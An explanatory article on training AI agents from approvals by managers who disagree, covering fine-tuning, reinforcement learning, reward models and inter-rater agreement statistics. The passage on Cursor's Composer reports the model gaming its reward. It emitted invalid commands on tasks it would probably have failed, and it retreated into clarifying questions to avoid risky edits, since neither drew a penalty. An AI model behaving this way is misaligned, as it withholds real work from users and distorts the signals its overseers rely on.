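# Training AI agents on approvals from managers who disagree

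## How an agent learns from managers' approvals

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that works through a task in several steps, such as reading documents, running other software and producing a piece of work. Companies give agents recurring jobs. *Introducing the Agent SDK*, Lalkaka's October 2026 announcement from the coding company Cursor, mentions reviewing code changes, running compliance workflows and investigating incidents. When a job ends in an action that costs money or reaches a customer, a company can have a person approve or reject the agent's proposal first. These decisions are stored in a database, and engineers can use them to change how the agent behaves.

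Learning from approvals becomes difficult when several managers give them, because the managers may hold the agent to different standards and the training data mixes their decisions together.

### The approval step

The Amazon Web Services (AWS) guidance *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* describes a typical design. Fixed rules sort the agent's proposed operations by risk. The agent may read data without approval. A low-risk change needs one reviewer, while payments, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval, sometimes from more than one person. When an operation needs approval, the workflow pauses and sends a reviewer the proposed action, the agent's reasoning and the data behind it, and the reviewer approves or denies the action. If nobody answers in time, the request goes to a second reviewer or to management, or the system blocks the operation.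 AWS advises against sending everything to a human, because tired reviewers start to approve requests without looking closely.

Suppose a retailer uses an agent to draft replies to refund requests, and three managers, A, B and C, review the drafts. Each draft goes to one manager, and the customer receives it only if that manager approves it. On comparable drafts, A approves 90%, B 70% and C 50%. The managers differ in severity, meaning how demanding an approver is regardless of the quality of the work. The approval rates don't show who is right, because C may catch policy errors that A misses or may just dislike apologetic emails.

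### Fine-tuning on approved work

A verdict changes nothing by itself. Engineers have several ways of turning it into different behaviour, and the simplest is fine-tuning. A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that it acquires in training, and fine-tuning continues that training on a small, chosen set of examples. For the refund agent, engineers would collect the approved replies, put each next to the customer's request, and adjust the weights to minimize

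loss = −Σ log P(next word of the approved reply | request, reply so far)

which makes the approved wording more probable the next time a similar request arrives.

In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a code-completion model at Tencent in this way, but their target was the code the developer finally kept, which might differ a good deal from the model's first proposal. They used 50,000 such examples and spent five months refining how they extracted and filtered them. Over that time, the share of suggestions that developers inside the company accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Outside users also accepted more, 37.55% against 25.01%, so the model had learned more than the habits of one company's staff. The method assumes that whatever the developer kept was good, though the researchers concede that it may have been a quick hack. At the refund desk, the equivalent target would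 be the reply a manager sent after rewriting the draft.

Fine-tuning of this kind does not use rejections. GitHub, which trained a model to suggest a programmer's next edit, found that good examples can show a model what a good suggestion looks like but can't explicitly teach it what makes one bad. GitHub first trained the model on finished pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues review before accepting them), which left out the abandoned edits and half-done rewrites made along the way. The resulting model so rarely suggested changes to unfinished code that it did worse than an ordinary language model.

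Throwing out rejections also gives lenient managers more influence than strict ones. If each manager reviews 100 comparable drafts, the training set contains 90 from A, 70 from B and 50 from C. A, the most lenient, supplies 43% of the examples, and C, the strictest, supplies 24%.

### Reinforcement learning on accepts and rejects

Reinforcement learning trains the agent on both approved and rejected outputs. Engineers assign each output a number, called the reward, and an algorithm changes the agent's weights to make outputs with high rewards more likely.

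Cursor has published an unusually detailed account of doing this with a product in daily use. (The product has since become Grok Build, as Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, reported on November 30.) Its Tab feature guesses a programmer's next edit and displays it, and the programmer presses the Tab key to accept. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified case. Say Cursor wants Tab to show a suggestion only when the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. An accepted suggestion then earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance of acceptance, showing the suggestion earns on average

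0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

which is above zero exactly when p is above 25%. Cursor's real reward also takes account of the size of the suggestion and of possible jumps to other places in the code.

Training runs in a loop. The model varies its suggestions somewhat at random, Cursor records which ones users accept, and the algorithm shifts the weights toward the choices that received higher rewards. The algorithm needs data from the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release each new version to users before the next step. One round takes one and a half to two hours, which is feasible because Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) dates the resulting release to September 12, 2025. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

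The product of those two figures, 0.79 × 1.28, is about 1.01, so assuming the same amount of use, programmers accepted roughly as many suggestions as before. The improvement came mostly from withholding suggestions they would have refused.

Cursor was applying the method to its coding agent, Composer, by March 2026, the date given by Daily Dose of Data Science. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor turns users' reactions into rewards and can release an improved version as often as every five hours. In a live comparison, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

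Cursor also had two failures when training Composer. It at first discarded every example in which the model sent an invalid command to another tool. Because these commands were never penalized, Composer began producing them on tasks it would probably have failed. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. At another point, Composer increasingly asked clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't be penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor fixed this by changing the reward. In both cases, the model had moved toward behavior that didn't receive negative verdicts. An agent handling refunds could do the same by passing difficult requests to a human.

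With Cursor's simplified reward, refund drafts of the same quality would earn an average of 0.65 from A, 0.45 from B and 0.25 from C. Cursor's users also differ from one another, but each programmer is judging suggestions meant for them. A manager who rejects a refund reply is acting for the company, which might not agree.

### Reward models and preference pairs

Three managers will never produce verdicts at Cursor's scale. Engineers usually address this by training a second model, called a reward model, on human judgments so that it can score the agent's outputs in place of people. The standard example is OpenAI's InstructGPT, from 2022. According to *Towards Semantic-based Agent Communication Networks* (2026), OpenAI fine-tuned a language model on human demonstrations, trained a reward model on people's rankings of pairs of outputs, and then used reinforcement learning to raise the language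 model's scores from the reward model.

The raw material here is the preference pair: two outputs for one task, one of them marked as better. To get from choices to scores, reward models commonly use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each output has a score r, and

P(output 1 preferred to output 2) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

If two options have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring option's chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible.

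The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding five points to both leaves it unchanged. This makes comparisons useful when managers differ in strictness. If C compares two drafts for the same request, C's strictness affects both equally and cancels out. But an approval record contains verdicts on single drafts, so someone has to construct the pairs. Pairing a rejected draft with the reply that the same manager wrote to replace it is fairly safe. Pairing a draft that A approved with one that C rejected is less safe, because the "better" draft may have been approved only because A is more lenient.

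Airbnb offers the nearest published parallel to the refund desk. In *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 40 support staff judged AI-drafted replies while serving customers, in more than 5,000 cases. The staff member saw two drafts in random order, marked one as slightly better, better or significantly better, recorded whether to adopt it, and wrote why. Airbnb trained its drafting model directly on these pairs, without a separate reward model. It also trained a smaller model on staff preferences to score replies during testing, and that model matched the experts' judgments about 80% of the time. After retraining, the adoption rate rose by 4.5%.

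The choice of training judgments affected the model's scores a good deal. Using only the clearer preferences raised the helpfulness score from 0.694 to 0.766 but lowered the score for citing the right company documents from 0.123 to 0.109. When Airbnb also required that the staff member had adopted the draft, helpfulness was 0.718 and citation was 0.137. Preferences and adoption decisions came from the same people judging the same work, but they affected the model somewhat differently.

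Collecting enough judgments is less of an obstacle than it was. Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind updated the reward model and the language model together as choices came in, and used the reward model's uncertainty to guide which outputs to explore (*Efficient Exploration at Scale*, 2026). With fewer than 20,000 choices, their method matched conventional training on 200,000. Airbnb's 40 staff each handled about 11 cases per day, and at that pace they would produce 20,000 comparisons in about nine working weeks.

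### Stored instructions

Feedback can also change an agent's behavior without changing its weights. Bugbot, Cursor's automatic code reviewer, turns feedback into written rules that serve as extra instructions in later reviews. Cursor introduced this feature in April 2026 in *Bugbot Learned Rules and MCP Support*. According to Zhao's *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*, a candidate rule can come from a developer's downvote, a reply explaining what was wrong, or a human reviewer's comment on a bug that Bugbot missed. Bugbot tests the candidate on new code changes, activates it once enough evidence accumulates, and can disable it if the feedback turns negative. By the time of the announcement, the feature was on in more than 110,000 code repositories and had generated over 44,000 rules.

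Some systems use a correction both to prompt the model and to collect training data. When a support worker edits an AI-written summary, the system in *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) adds the edit directly to the model's later prompts. It also logs the text before and after the edit as material for preference pairs. Other companies have so far improved their agents without training them. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) reports higher customer satisfaction across five deployed agents from better prompts and evaluation, and leaves fine-tuning to future work.

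If the refund desk's agent has stored a written rule such as "never offer cash after 30 days", a manager can read it, ask whose rule it is, and delete it, which nobody can do with a model weight. But a rule that began with one of C's rejections may then apply to every draft, including the ones that go to A.

### What the approval record holds

All these methods start from the approval record, the stored set of work items and verdicts. AWS recommends logging the reviewer's identity, the times of the request and the response, the operation, the decision and any escalation. A few lines from the refund desk might look like this:

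| Request | Approver | Verdict | Reason | Second verdict | Why this approver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged parcel | A | Approve | – | – | – |
| Late return | C | Reject | – | – | – |
| Late return | C | Approve | – | – | – |
| Wrong size | B | Approve | – | – | – |

An ordinary log tends to lack the last three columns. Reasons are the easiest to add. AWS suggests that approval software keep them, and in August GitHub (2026) introduced a menu that lets developers mark an AI reviewer's comment as "Addressed", "Won't fix" or "Incorrect" when they close it. "Won't fix" and "Incorrect" are quite different reasons for rejecting a comment, and a log that recorded only the rejection would not distinguish them.

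Research on chat users gives some idea of how much an agent could learn from managers' reasons. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, asked models to revise answers that users had complained about. The larger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases when it saw the complaint and in 70% when it did not. But an AI filter judged that only 47.9% of the complaints would apply to everyone asking the same question. Others were personal, as when a user asked for a pasta recipe and said in the next message that it had to be vegan. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that training on the content of complaints helped with short questions but not with longer, more complex ones. They also noticed users praising models for going along with harmful requests, so even approval can be a poor guide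 to good work. Managers, unlike chat users, have a policy to apply, but "too long" from manager C could still reflect either company policy or C's taste.

A second verdict takes another manager's time, and a workflow that needs one approval moves on as soon as it has one. Without double review, in which two or more approvers judge the same item independently, no one can tell from the record whether a manager is strict or happened to receive worse drafts. Airbnb's "agreement" scores don't fill this gap, because they compare a staff member's annotations with that same person's reply to the customer, not with a colleague's opinion.

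Some entries aren't judgments. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, a guide to building a system like Cursor's, records a rejection whenever the user doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. A refund draft that the system blocked because C was at lunch could likewise enter the record as a rejection. Other entries are missing. AWS lets reviewers approve a routine kind of operation once, and matching operations then go through without a new verdict.

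The remaining factor is the reviewer assignment, the rule or habit that decides which approver sees which work. It might follow a schedule or a product line, or a team leader may like to send awkward cases to C. AWS's list of things to log doesn't include it. If late returns go to C and damaged parcels go to A, replies about late returns will fail half the time and replies about damaged parcels will nearly always pass. The agent may then become too timid about late returns and careless about damaged parcels. If the two managers swapped assignments, the pattern would reverse, even though the drafts and the company's refund policy had stayed the same.

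The company presumably wants the agent to learn an organizational standard, a rule for acceptable work that the company would endorse no matter who did the reviewing. No published experiment seems to have trained an agent on several managers' verdicts inside one company and then tested whether it would have learned the same thing had the reviews been assigned differently. The evidence has to come from related research on how people rate things, how statisticians combine their ratings, and what models learn from conflicting preferences.

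## Measuring agreement between approvers

Managers A, B and C approve 90%, 70% and 50% of comparable refund drafts, but a real company wouldn't know that the drafts were comparable. To find out how much its managers disagree, it has to give two of them the same drafts and compare their verdicts. Different ways of comparing the same verdicts can give quite different results.

### Four measures

Percent agreement is the share of drafts on which two managers give the same verdict. It is easy to understand, but it can make people look more reliable than they are because some verdicts match by luck, as James (2026) warns in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures for language data. Two managers who each approved 80% of drafts at random would still agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

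Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement, and Pₑ is the agreement expected if each manager kept the same approval rate but gave verdicts at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement equal to chance, and negative when the managers disagree more often than they would by chance. It is suited to cases where the same two managers judge every draft.

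At most companies, the pairs would change from draft to draft. Krippendorff's alpha allows for that, and for any number of managers and missing verdicts. It starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

For approve-or-reject verdicts, Dₒ is the share of paired verdicts that differ. Dₑ is the share that would differ if someone drew pairs at random from all the verdicts, ignoring who gave them. On a five-point scale, alpha can also give more weight to a disagreement between 1 and 5 than to one between 4 and 5.

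The intraclass correlation (ICC), which is meant for numerical scores, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the drafts. The absolute-agreement version counts differences in approvers' severity as error, while the consistency version ignores them. If C always scored drafts three points below A, the consistency ICC would be 1 and the absolute-agreement ICC would be lower. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating both, since a gap between them is a sign of systematic differences between raters.

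All these measures need two approvers to review the same draft. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, examined how researchers score AI agents and found three benchmarks that rely on a single fixed rule. Their reliability is undefined because there is no second rater. Agreement is also undefined for a draft with one verdict, so a refund desk with 10,000 drafts, 100 of them reviewed by two approvers, can measure agreement only on those 100.

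The two reviews also have to be independent. Exam boards often bring in a third rater when two scores are far apart, which makes the final scores look very reliable. Brennan points out in *Performance Assessments From the Perspective of Generalizability Theory* that this can distort the result if the original scores influence the third rater. A manager who can see that a colleague has already approved a draft could be influenced in much the same way.

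### Two disagreements with the same kappa

Suppose A and C review the same 100 drafts. A approves 90, and C approves 50 of those 90. At another company, managers D and E also review 100 drafts. Each approves 50, but they have only 30 approvals in common.

| | A and C | D and E |
|---|---|---|
| Both approve | 50 | 30 |
| Only A / only D approves | 40 | 20 |
| Only C / only E approves | 0 | 20 |
| Both reject | 10 | 30 |
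| Percent agreement | 60% | 60% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Chance agreement is 50% for both pairs (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 for A and C, and 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 for D and E). Kappa is therefore 0.10 / 0.50 = 0.20 for both.

But the two pairs disagree in different ways. C never approves a draft that A rejects, so they may well rank the drafts in the same order and differ only in how strict they are. If C became more lenient, they could agree completely. D and E are equally strict but prefer different drafts. Perhaps D wants short replies and E wants apologetic ones, in which case making either of them more lenient wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

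Using kappa also puts A and C at a less obvious disadvantage. Because their approval rates are 90% and 50%, they can agree on at most 60 drafts in 100, which limits their kappa to 0.20, while D and E could have reached 1.

Alpha does differ between the two pairs. A and C's 200 verdicts include 140 approvals and 60 rejections, so two verdicts drawn at random would differ 42% of the time. A and C actually differ on 40% of drafts, so alpha is only about 0.05. (Alpha differs from Cohen's kappa when two raters approve at different rates, as they do here, although James says the two measures are equal for two raters with complete data.) A and C probably have more in common than someone who saw only the 0.05 would conclude. The four counts at the top of the table are more informative than any of the measures below them.

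### When nearly everything passes

Kappa can also be low when two managers almost always agree. Say F and G each approve 97 drafts out of 100 and have 95 approvals in common. They both reject one draft, so they agree on 96%. But chance agreement is already 94.18%, and kappa is

(0.96 − 0.9418) / (1 − 0.9418) ≈ 0.31

Feinstein and Cicchetti described this kind of result in 1990, and statisticians have argued about it since, for instance in *Paradoxical Behaviors of Cohen's Kappa*. It seems less paradoxical if one looks at the rejections. Between them, F and G rejected five drafts, but they both rejected only one of these. That is a poor result if the company wants to teach its agent what a bad reply looks like, and one can't see it from the 96% agreement alone.

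Still, the 0.31 depends on very few drafts. If F and G had both rejected two drafts instead of one, with the same approval rates, kappa would be 0.66. If they had no rejections in common, it would be −0.03. James recommends reporting a confidence interval for reasons like this, and notes that some researchers add another measure, Gwet's AC1, when one answer is much more common. AC1 estimates chance agreement differently and comes to about 0.96 for F and G. If both managers approved everything, perhaps because they had stopped reading, percent agreement would be 100%, but kappa would be undefined because its formula would divide zero by zero.

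Researchers often label these numbers on a scale where a kappa above 0.21 is "fair" and one above 0.61 is "substantial". Caban objects that the scale was made for human raters in behavioral science and has no authority in evaluating AI. Caban proposes an alpha of at least 0.67 for exploratory work and 0.80 where scores decide whether a system is deployed. A stricter threshold would help in deciding whether to worry, but A and C would fail it just as D and E would, and the two companies need different remedies.

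### Level, pattern and occasion noise

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein use the word noise for unwanted variation in judgments that ought to be identical. They divide it into types, which are easy to recognize at the refund desk:

- Level noise is a difference in severity. C rejects more drafts than A, whatever the drafts are about.
- Pattern noise is a difference in how people react to particular kinds of work. B might be average overall but unusually hard on late returns.
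- Occasion noise is variation within one person. A might approve a draft on Friday afternoon that A would have rejected on Monday.

In the version that *Precision in the Face of Noise* explains to cancer doctors, the types add up as squares, with occasion noise included in pattern noise:

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

In *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024) had people judge things like whether a sentence was plausible. To calculate level noise, they averaged each person's answers and took the standard deviation of those averages. A and C have averages of 0.9 and 0.5, so their level noise is 0.2. D and E have the same average, so their level noise is zero even though they disagree on 40 drafts.

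Kejriwal and colleagues found pattern noise harder to measure. They began with the standard deviation of the questions' average answers, but this can be above zero even when everyone agrees. If everyone agrees that 60 sentences out of 100 are plausible, for example, the figure is 0.49. So they added a second version, which takes the standard deviation of the answers to each question and then the standard deviation of those results. This version gives zero for perfect agreement, but it also gives zero for two managers who disagree on every draft, because the amount of disagreement is the same each time.

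### Generalizability theory

A better way to separate the types is generalizability theory, which psychologists developed for educational testing. It treats each score as a sum of effects and estimates how much of the total variance comes from each one. If every manager judges every draft once, the model is

score = overall average + draft + manager + remainder

The draft effect is how good the managers as a group consider the draft. The manager effect is severity, or level noise. The remainder contains both pattern noise and occasion noise, which can't be separated when each manager gives only one verdict per draft.

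An analysis of variance, a standard statistical method, produces the estimates. With an approval as 1 and a rejection as 0, the two pairs of managers come out like this (in rounded percentages):

| Source of variance | A and C | D and E |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts | 20% | 20% |
| Severity | 31% | 0% |
| Remainder | 48% | 80% |

The difference between the pairs is now visible. But the 48% for A and C is misleading if they rank the drafts identically. It arises because a yes-or-no verdict doesn't record how close a draft was to the line, and the difference in severity changes the verdict on 40 of the 100 drafts. Models made for such verdicts, including the many-facet Rasch model, put severity on an underlying scale instead.

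To measure occasion noise, a company would have to give managers some of the same drafts again on another day, ideally without their noticing. A manager who is harsh on late returns both times adds to pattern noise, while one who changes their verdict adds to occasion noise. Ordinary records rarely allow this distinction. *Examining rater and occasion influences in observational assessments* describes ratings of medical students in which each student had different raters, and each rater observed on different occasions. The analysis could estimate how much the students differed, but it couldn't separate a rater's severity from that rater's reaction to a particular student, or isolate the effect of the occasion.

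Ratings of employees have a similar problem. Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues note in *The Implications of Unconfounding Multisource Performance Ratings* that raters usually overlap haphazardly, so raters 1 and 2 might judge one employee and raters 1 and 3 the next. Statistical software can handle some of this irregular overlap. But if a group contains only one supervisor, no software can separate that person's habits from how supervisors generally see things. Likewise, if C is the only manager who reviews late returns, C's severity can't be separated from the difficulty of late returns.

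Ward, Jones and Bornmann (2026) applied this approach to 239,521 ratings of published biomedical papers by 12,649 experts in *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment*. In their simplest model, differences in the experts' severity accounted for 26% of the variance in ratings and differences between the papers for 18%. They then let each expert give different weight to features of a paper, such as a new method or usefulness for teaching. In that model, severity accounted for 11.5% of the variance, these personal weightings for 49.5%, and papers and journals together for 7%. The share for personal weightings fell to 0.6% when they shuffled the features at random among the papers, so the model's flexibility alone doesn't explain the 49.5%.

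A model like this should have many papers with several ratings each, but here the average was about 1.2 ratings per paper. The experts also chose which papers to review and labeled the papers' features themselves, so the labels may partly reflect their opinions. When Ward and colleagues kept only papers rated by at least two experts, and experts who had rated at least two papers, the estimate for severity shrank while the estimate for personal weightings hardly changed.

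Once a company has such estimates, it can calculate how much additional reviewing would improve reliability. Brennan's *Generalizability Theory* (1992) does this for an imaginary writing test. The variance is 0.25 for the writers' ability, 0.02 for the raters' severity and 0.04 for raters ranking the writers differently. The essay topics contribute more than the raters, with 0.06 for some topics being harder than others and 0.15 for writers doing better on some than on others. The remaining variance is 0.12. Averaging over several raters or topics divides the matching variances by their number. With two raters and three topics, the reliability is 0.74 for ranking the writers and 0.68 for judging them against a fixed standard, where severity and hard topics also count as errors. Approving a draft is a judgment against a fixed standard, so the second kind of reliability is the relevant one.

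### Averaging several managers

If the company only wants to know what an extra manager per draft would add, there is a shortcut, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910. If one rater has reliability r, the average of k raters has reliability

rₖ = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If one manager's scores have a reliability of 0.65, averaging the scores of two managers raises it to 0.79, three to 0.85 and five to 0.90. A reliability of 0.65 means that 65% of the variance in one manager's scores comes from differences between the drafts and 35% is error. Averaging three managers' scores keeps the variance from the drafts at 0.65 but cuts the error variance to 0.35 / 3, or about 0.117, so the reliability is 0.65 / (0.65 + 0.117), or 0.85. For approvals, the average is the share of managers who approve. A majority vote loses some of that information because it treats 3–0 and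 2–1 as the same result.

The formula assumes that the managers make independent errors. Managers who had the same training, or who eat lunch together, may well make the same ones. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives a correction: if errors have a correlation of ρ, then k judgments are worth only

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, three managers are worth 1.5, and even a hundred would be worth slightly less than 2. The reliability of three managers' average is then 0.74 instead of 0.85.

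Shared errors also raise agreement. In the same example, the correlation between two managers' scores would be 0.825, because half of the error is common to both. A company that took 0.825 as its single-rater reliability would calculate a reliability of 0.93 for three managers, when the true figure is 0.74.

### Agreeing on the wrong standard

*Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, compares judgment to shooting at a target. One team is biased. Its shots are systematically off target, so anyone could predict roughly where the next one would land. Managers can share a bias too. Suppose the retailer changed its policy in March to promise cash refunds for damaged goods, and A, B and C all missed the announcement. They would reject every draft that offered cash and approve every draft that offered store credit. Kappa would be 1, and an agent that learned from their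 verdicts would reliably break the new policy.

Caban points out that when managers agree on a distorted signal, they are agreeing on the distortion. To detect a shared mistake, the company needs evidence beyond the managers' verdicts, such as the text of the policy or later complaints from customers. Agreement can also rise for bad reasons. James notes that tight deadlines encourage superficial judgments, and two managers in a hurry may agree because both checked only that a reply was polite.

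Even when managers agree and are right, they may be right about only part of the work. In 1989–90, California tested students' science skills with five practical tasks, and three raters scored all the answers. The variances Brennan reports imply a correlation of about 0.84 between two raters' scores for the same task. But students who did well on one task often did badly on another, so one rater's score on one task had a reliability of only about 0.32 as a measure of general science skill. Similarly, A and C could agree about nearly every reply on damaged parcels and still know very little about how the agent handles late returns.

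## How much managers and reviewers disagree in practice

No published study seems to have given one agent's work to several managers at the same company and compared their verdicts. The nearest evidence comes from people in other jobs. Insurance underwriters share an employer, as A, B and C do, but they set prices instead of approving drafts. Conference committees accept or reject papers, and researchers have had two committees judge the same ones. Software maintainers judge agents' work every day, but each piece of work rarely gets more than one verdict.

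### The insurance noise audit

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein recommend that companies measure disagreement with a noise audit. The company gives the same realistic case to several people who do the same job, asks each for a precise answer such as a dollar amount, and looks at how far apart the answers are. Kahneman told Nesterak in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’* that the auditors don't need to know the correct answer, because if the judgments vary, the errors must vary too.

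The best-known audit took place in 2015 at a large insurer, with 48 underwriters according to Insurance Thought Leadership. Each underwriter set a premium for the same cases. For each pair of underwriters, the auditors divided the difference between the two premiums by their average, as Kahneman explained on Freakonomics. *How noisy is your company?* (strategy+business, 2021) reports a median difference of 55% for underwriters, and 43% for claims adjusters deciding how much to pay on identical claims. At 55%, one underwriter might quote $7,250 and another $12,750, so a customer assigned to the second would pay 76% more for the same cover.

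The insurer's executives had expected a difference of about 10%, which was also the median guess among 828 senior executives in various industries whom Kahneman and his co-authors asked. One executive at the insurer estimated that the inconsistency in underwriting cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year, counting both customers lost to high quotes and losses on policies priced too low. The retailer therefore shouldn't rely on asking A, B and C how much they disagree, because they have had little chance to find out if each of them reviews different drafts.

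Like the refund desk, the audit involves people who work for one employer, do the same job and judge identical cases. But its percentages don't show how often managers would give conflicting verdicts, because managers who would choose different amounts can still approve the same draft. If A thinks a customer deserves $40 and C thinks $70, they are 55% apart, like the underwriters, yet both might approve a draft that offers $55.

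### Supervisors rating the same employee

Psychologists have studied for decades how closely two supervisors agree when they rate the same employee. They usually report the correlation between the two supervisors' ratings, called interrater reliability. For years the standard figure was 0.52, from Viswesvaran and colleagues' 1996 review of 40 studies.

Newer estimates are higher. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) combines 132 independent samples, using a method that keeps the largest from dominating, and reports an interrater reliability of 0.65. Speer, Delacruz and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-analytical estimates of interrater reliability for direct supervisor performance ratings*, also found 0.65, from 22 samples in which both raters directly supervised the employee. They argue that earlier estimates were too low because some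 studies had compared a direct supervisor's ratings with those of a more senior leader.

Reliability varies by job. It was 0.57 when the employee being rated was a manager and 0.68 when the employee was not, and the 2024 meta-analysis recommends using figures for the particular job or workplace rather than one overall average. Drafting refund replies looks more like non-managerial work. But approvals at the refund desk are used in practice, and Speer and colleagues found a reliability of 0.60 for ratings that companies used, compared with 0.67 for ratings that supervisors gave only for research.

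A rough calculation shows what such a correlation would mean for verdicts. Assume that each manager privately scores every draft, that the scores follow a bell curve, and that managers approve a draft if its score is above the overall average. If the scores of two managers have a correlation of r, they give different verdicts on a share of drafts equal to

arccos(r) / π

If two supervisors' judgments correlate at 0.52, they would disagree on 33% of drafts. At the newer research's estimate of 0.65, they would disagree on 27%, which is somewhat better but still too much disagreement to treat supervisors as interchangeable.

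Two managers reading the same draft might agree more often than two supervisors rating an employee, because the managers see exactly the same thing, while the supervisors may know the employee from different projects. Research in fields such as healthcare and occupational safety, where two raters typically watch the same person do the same task, has found provisional reliabilities of about 0.80. At that level, the rate of conflicting verdicts would fall to 20%.

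The 0.80 comes from a review cited in *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability*, by Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues. Their own results are less encouraging. In their data, 244 superiors rated 392 managers at a British manufacturer, with about two raters per manager. When one superior scored one aspect of a manager's work, 70% of the variance came from effects involving the rater and only 29% from how good the manager was in general. When scores were averaged over all aspects and raters, each share was about 50%. The superiors had practiced on mock assessments and discussed their ratings beforehand, so a lack of training doesn't easily explain the result.

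Differences in severity made up 17% to 22% of the variance, depending on how much averaging Jackson and colleagues did. Differences in how superiors saw particular people made up 26% to 34%. A second sample of 342 managers at various British firms gave similar overall results, but the researchers couldn't separate severity from these personal views in that sample.

Even after averaging, the reliability of the manufacturer's ratings was only 0.50, while the meta-analysis gives 0.57 for managers' unaveraged ratings. A company that borrowed the published figure could therefore overestimate the reliability of its own managers' ratings. Kahneman and his co-authors are more pessimistic than any of these studies. According to strategy+business, they say 70% to 80% of the variance in performance appraisals is unrelated to performance. All such estimates depend on treating the rater's influence as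 error, which some psychologists dispute.

### Two committees, one set of papers

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, accepts roughly a quarter of submitted papers. In 2014 the organizers, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent about 10% of the submissions to two independent committees. The 2021 organizers repeated the experiment on a larger scale. The 2021 committees didn't know that anyone else was judging the same paper, so their decisions were largely independent.

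The percentages and kappas below are calculated from counts published in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023).

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accept | 22 | 99 |
| Only one accepts | 43 | 203 |
| Neither accepts | 101 | 580 |
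| Conflicting decisions | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.33 | 0.34 |

The denominator for 2021 includes 118 papers that the authors withdrew after seeing their first reviews. A withdrawal ends the process for both copies of a paper, so it doesn't really show that the two committees agreed. The committees disagreed on 27% of the remaining papers.

Committees that accepted the same share of papers at random would have disagreed on 35% of papers. The real committees disagreed less often, but a second committee was much less likely to agree with an acceptance than with a rejection. In 2021, the other committee would have rejected 50.6% of the papers that one committee accepted, and accepted only 14.9% of those it didn't.

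Managers F and G approved nearly everything and had only one rejection in common. The NeurIPS committees also agreed on few of their rare verdicts. One committee picked 29 papers for special presentations and the other picked 25, with 3 in common. One set of reviewers flagged 23 papers for ethical concerns and the other flagged 22, again with 3 in common. At a refund desk, the rare verdict would usually be rejection. If the desk's managers rejected about a quarter of all drafts and agreed no better than the NeurIPS committees, another manager would have approved around half of the rejected drafts.

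Beygelzimer and colleagues showed the senior reviewers of the disputed papers what the other committee had written, and got answers about 99 of the 203. In 48% of the responses, the reviewer said the paper was borderline. In 45%, the reviewer stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7%, the reviewer thought the other committee had been right. In some cases, one committee had found a faulty proof or a very similar earlier paper that the other had missed.

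Borderline cases clearly account for some of the disagreement. The rate of conflicting decisions fell from 23.0% to 16.0% when the researchers excluded conflicts in which one committee had marked its decision as nearly going the other way. But on 24 papers, the two committees reached opposite decisions even though the members within each committee agreed with one another, so those papers are hard to describe as borderline.

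Cortes and Lawrence also modeled individual reviewers, using around 6,000 scores from 2014. They split the variance in scores into 1.28 for the quality reviewers agreed on, 0.24 for reviewers' severity and 1.27 for individual reviewers' opinions of particular papers. Severity accounts for about 9% of the total. These components ranked in the same order among the British superiors and among the experts who rated biomedical papers in the study by Ward and colleagues. If the refund desk is similar, the strictness C is known for may be the most visible difference among the managers but not the largest, and correcting for it would leave most of the disagreement in place.

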